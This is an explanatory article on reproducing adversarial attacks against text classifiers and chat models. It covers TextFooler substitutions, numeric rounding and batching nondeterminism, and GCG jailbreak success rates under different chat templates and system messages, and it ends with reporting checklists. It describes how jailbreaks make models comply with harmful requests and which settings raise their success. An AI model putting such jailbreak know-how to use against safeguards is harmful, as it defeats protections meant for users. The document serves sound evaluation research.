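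Suppose TextFooler is choosing between "misuses" and "squanders" to replace "wastes". The classifier computes its raw score for "negative" by adding three numbers, rounding to three digits after each addition.

| Substitute | Parts | Added from left to right | Last two parts added first |
|---|---|---|---|
| misuses | 1.00, 0.004, 0.004 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| squanders | 1.00, 0.006, −0.004 | 1.01 | 1.00 |

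For "misuses", adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 gives the same result. If the two small parts are added to each other first, they make 0.008, and the total of 1.008 rounds to 1.01. TextFooler keeps the substitute with the lower score for the correct label, so it picks "misuses" with the first order of addition and "squanders" with the second.

TextFooler follows the same rules in both runs, but every later step depends on that choice. After "misuses", the attack replaces "dull" with "lacklustre", which changes the label, and it stops after two edits. Suppose that after "squanders", the best substitute for "dull" is "drab", which leaves the probability of "negative" at 0.53. The attack then has to replace "cast" as well, and succeeds after three edits with "A drab script squanders a gifted troupe". It would have failed if no substitute for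 the remaining words had worked.

Real computers keep more than three digits, but language models often run in BF16, a coarse 16-bit number format. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.125 apart. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how this rounding can change a language model's output at temperature zero. Where two answers to the same question diverged, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. The other run gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. The ratio of the first two probabilities is almost exactly $e^{0.125}$, which fits a gap of one rounding step between the raw scores.

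Close comparisons can affect the results even when they are rare. If an attack makes ten replacements and rounding has a 1% chance of changing each choice, about one altered text in ten will differ on a second run. The success rate may barely change, because most of the texts that differ will probably still fool the model.

### How much the outputs vary

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They kept the prompts fixed and the temperature at zero, and varied the type and number of graphics processors (GPUs) and the batch size across 12 configurations. For one model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, over 90% of the answers to MATH-500 problems diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32, a 32-bit format.

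Accuracy varied much less than the answers did. On MATH-500, the standard deviation of that model's accuracy in BF16 was about 1 percentage point across the configurations. On AIME'24, a set of competition problems, it was 9 points, but the set has only 30 problems, so each one counts for 3.3 points. The experiment didn't involve attacks, but an attack that uses such a model as its target, writer or judge would be subject to the same variation. Most of that variation probably wouldn't show in the success rate on a large test set.

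Yuan and colleagues attribute the variation to parallel threads, which can finish in a different order each time and so change the order of additions. Thinking Machines Lab quotes this explanation and disputes it. Its researchers repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one GPU, and the results were identical bit for bit. But the result for one row changed when they computed that row alone instead of in a large batch, because the software uses different routines for different batch sizes. A hosted model's batch size depends on how many other people are using the model, so its answers vary even though each calculation is deterministic.

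The measurements by Yuan and colleagues fit this second explanation at least as well as their own, since the team deliberately changed the batch size and the hardware. If threads were the cause, scores could vary even on a private machine running nothing else, whereas if batch size is the cause, an attacker with a private copy of the target can usually get the same scores by sending the same texts in the same batches.

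Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were the same for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". When the researchers switched to routines that add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

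A model can answer the same prompt differently when a program processes it in a batch with other prompts. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) presents a software toolbox for attacks on chat models, and its developers tested this effect on Llama 3.1 8B with prompts of different lengths. Over 256 tokens, the usual batching code reproduced the answer that the model gave to a prompt on its own only 19% of the time, while their replacement code did so 71% of the time. The developers judge the usual code's deviations to be far larger than limited precision would explain, so some of them are probably software faults.

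The toolbox did not help every model. The appendix gives the average number of tokens that matched the single-prompt answer:

| Model | Usual code | AdversariaLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5 | 52.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 23.3 | 52.2 |
| Ministral 8B | 23.1 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 23.7 | 30.2 |
| Phi-3 mini | 54.5 | 45.6 |
| Zephyr R2D2 | 0.5 | 110.0 |

Phi-3 did slightly worse with the new code. The Llama 3.1 figures are also inconsistent with the 71%. If 71% of the 256-token answers had matched fully, the average match would be at least 182 tokens, not 53. The two results must come from different tests or use different measures. Both show a large improvement, but neither gives a reliable estimate of how often a batched attack on Llama will repeat exactly.

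### Remedies and their cost

More precise arithmetic makes rounding errors too small to reverse most comparisons. Running a model entirely in FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast method stores the model's parameters in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits for each calculation. It used 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept the share of diverging answers below 3.4%.

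Adding numbers in a fixed order removes the cause of the variation, though only on the same hardware and software. In the Thinking Machines Lab test, this raised the time for 1,000 short answers from 26 seconds to 42. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving language models, have since added modes that work this way. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for this mode can slow down the other requests on a server, cutting its output by 56%. This helps explain why few hosted models offer it.

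Newer methods let the order of calculations depend on the shape of the batch but keep that shape constant. *BlockLock* (2026) reports a slowdown of 5.4–6.9%, in tests where vLLM's own deterministic mode more than doubled the running time. *CoRun* (2026), which pads batches to fixed shapes, reports 15–324% more output than the modes with a fixed order. The developers made these measurements themselves, but the results suggest that lost speed will soon be a weak reason not to make scores repeatable on a private server.

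Turning on a deterministic mode does not guarantee identical scores. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared raw scores bit for bit while varying four things a server may change on its own: the batch, how it splits a long prompt, whether it processes tokens together or one at a time, and whether it reuses stored work from an earlier prompt. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four deterministic configurations matched every time. With Gemma 3 4B, all four configurations produced mismatches for every type of change. Their own server matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but ran more slowly than the default modes.

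Reusing earlier calculations matters especially for word-replacement attacks, which send hundreds of texts that begin with the same words. The server can keep its calculations for the shared opening and compute only the rest. In its default mode, vLLM gave identical scores with and without this reuse in only 3 of 14 comparisons, on both models. A text's score can therefore depend on which texts the attack tried before it.

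### When another team runs the attack

In the best-known failed replication of a word-level attack, Yoo and colleagues could not reproduce the results of MHA, which uses Metropolis-Hastings sampling, so they left it out of their benchmark. They report this in one sentence of a footnote, which doesn't specify the result they tried to reproduce, the figures they got or the code they used. The cause could be an error in the original experiments, a detail missing from the paper or a mistake in the new code, none of which perfect arithmetic would have fixed.

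The footnote is therefore poor evidence that the attack doesn't work. Ni and colleagues later reported a much lower success rate for MHA on IMDB reviews than the original paper had, but they attacked a different kind of classifier, so their result isn't conclusive either.

Attacks also change when someone reimplements them. The TextFooler paper sets the minimum similarity between an old and a new word at 0.7, while the version that Morris and colleagues tested used 0.5. Yoo and colleagues' genetic and swarm searches enforce the constraints differently from the originals. Results that two papers report for "TextFooler" or "the genetic attack" may therefore come from different attacks, and a team that fails to match a published figure can't tell whether the search, the filter or the model is responsible.

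*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such details matter by running GCG against the chat model Llama 3.1 8B in six setups. GCG uses gradients to find a string of tokens that makes a model comply with a harmful request. The setups differed in the chat template (the hidden text that marks who is speaking), the rule for filtering out unusable tokens and the number format. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85% with a system message (standing instructions placed before the request) and was 47% without one.

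Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, since GCG picks its trial tokens partly at random. The paper also attributes a drop of 14 points to storing the model in 8 bits, but this figure comes from setups with different chat templates. With the same template, the rate fell from 77% to 71%. The drop to 47% is much harder to explain by chance, and readers can't anticipate it if a paper leaves out the system message.

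Other differences are easy to miss. Some chat templates insert the current date, so the same code sends a different prompt on a different day. Some programs also test token sequences that nobody could produce by typing, because the tokenizer would split the typed text differently. After *AdversariaLLM* corrected this and related faults, GCG's success rate on Llama 2 rose by up to 28% with the same model, data and attack.

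Large organisations have the same difficulties. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry group that maintains AI benchmarks, reports that its team could not always reproduce published success rates. The reasons it gives are differences in models and settings, and the age of some attacks, which newer models may resist better. For its own tests, the team chose the configuration of each attack that succeeded most often on the models tested. This is a fair way to show an attack at its best, but picking the highest of several noisy results tends to overstate how often the attack will succeed on the next model.

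### Target models that change

A provider can retrain a hosted model or add a filter without changing the model's name. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024) lists "evolving proprietary APIs" among the reasons published attacks on chat models are hard to reproduce. If an attack succeeds on 60% of requests in March and 20% in September, the provider may have blocked it, or the attacker's hosted writing model or the judge may have changed.

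Dates help only if they show when the test took place. JailbreakBench's public table dates every entry, but these appear to be the attacks' publication dates. One Llama 2 entry is dated 1 March 2023, four months before Meta released the model. This does no harm for a model with downloadable parameters, because anyone can still test the same copy. But if the model were hosted, a reader could not tell from such a date which version was attacked.

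A model's name can also refer to several sets of parameters. The next version of the MLCommons benchmark will identify models by checkpoint, the exact saved parameters, instead of by the provider's name for them, in order to exclude models that helped write or judge the attacks. The checkpoint would also let another team confirm that it is attacking the same model. If the provider doesn't disclose it, the team can run the same attack on an unchanging local model on the same days. If the success rate falls on the hosted model but not on the local one, a change in the attack or the judge probably didn't cause the drop.

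### Stored texts and new attacks

One way to avoid most of these problems is to run the attack once, save the altered texts and send the same texts to every model. JailbreakBench keeps such a collection, which records the prompt, the model's response, the verdict and the number of queries for each attempt, along with the attack's settings. A stored set makes the inputs exactly repeatable. People also need to check it only once, which helps considerably because so few altered texts passed AdvGLUE's checks.

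Reusing texts made to fool one model can make another look more robust than it is. Jin and colleagues found that BERT resisted most of the IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool a convolutional network, but few of those altered to fool BERT itself. Testing BERT only on the first set would have made it seem highly robust.

Chao and colleagues likewise note that texts prepared against an undefended model give only a lower limit on how often a determined attacker would succeed against the defended one. A high failure rate on a stored set, such as Lan and colleagues' saved edits, is good evidence that a model is weak, but a low rate is little evidence that it is robust.

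Stored sets also become less reliable as tests over time, because developers can train on them. Chao and colleagues suggest their collection as a starting point for such training. A model trained on the saved texts may pass the test but fail on a new set from the same attack. Beyer and colleagues propose keeping training and test texts separate and releasing new test texts regularly, such as every quarter.

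Rerunning the attack tests the model being evaluated, since the search adapts to it. However, every model then faces different texts, each of which may have lost its meaning, and the result depends on seeds, query limits and rounding. Stored texts are therefore better for detecting whether one model has changed between two dates. A claim that a model is robust requires a new attack, and researchers should save the texts it produces so that others can check them.

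### What to record

A report on any attack should identify the input texts, the source of substitutes, each filter with its version and threshold, the query limit, the rule for success and the denominator of the success rate. For the target, it should give the checkpoint, number format, hardware, batch size, serving software and date of the test. With vLLM and SGLang, it should also state whether the deterministic mode was on. *Detent* (2026) shows that turning it on takes a single setting in each. The most useful record is the complete input at every step. *AdversariaLLM* saves this input as token IDs, so even an inserted date appears in the record.

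The rest depends on the attack:

| Attack | Also record | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy or beam search | word order, beam width, rule for breaking ties | one if the target's scores are stable |
| Genetic, swarm or sampling attack | all seeds, population size, number of steps, stopping rule | five or more seeds |
| Rewriting by a language model | the writer's checkpoint, full prompts, temperature, every rewrite | several complete runs, unless the writer's output is fixed |
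| Any attack on a model that answers at random | temperature, calls per text, any-of-N or all-of-k rule, judge and its settings | new calls on each returned text, and equal calls on the unaltered one |
| Stored texts | the attack and model that produced them, version of the set, human checks | one if the target's answers are stable |

Every success rate also needs an interval, even when the attack is deterministic, because a different sample of texts could give a different rate. Beyer and colleagues note that few papers on chat-model safety report one. In their example, an attack that succeeds on 75 of 150 requests has a 95% interval of about 42% to 58%.

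Repeating an attack with different seeds shows how much its success rate varies on the same texts. Suppose that a genetic attack on 500 reviews succeeds on 36%, 37%, 38%, 39% and 40% of them with five seeds. The average is 38%, and the usual 95% interval for the mean of five runs extends about 2 points on either side. That interval accounts only for the choice of seeds. The interval for new reviews is wider, about 4 points on either side for a single run at 38%, and more seeds narrow it only slightly if the attack tends to succeed on the same reviews each time. Reporting only the spread between seeds therefore makes the result look more precise than it is.

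When two attacks use the same texts, the report should also count the texts on which only one of them succeeded. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on 200 of 500 reviews and another on 215. If the second succeeded on all of the first attack's 200 and on 15 more, chance is a very unlikely explanation for the gap. If the first alone succeeded on 50 reviews and the second alone on 65, the gap could easily be luck. The success rates are the same in both cases, so a reader needs the counts to know which case applies.
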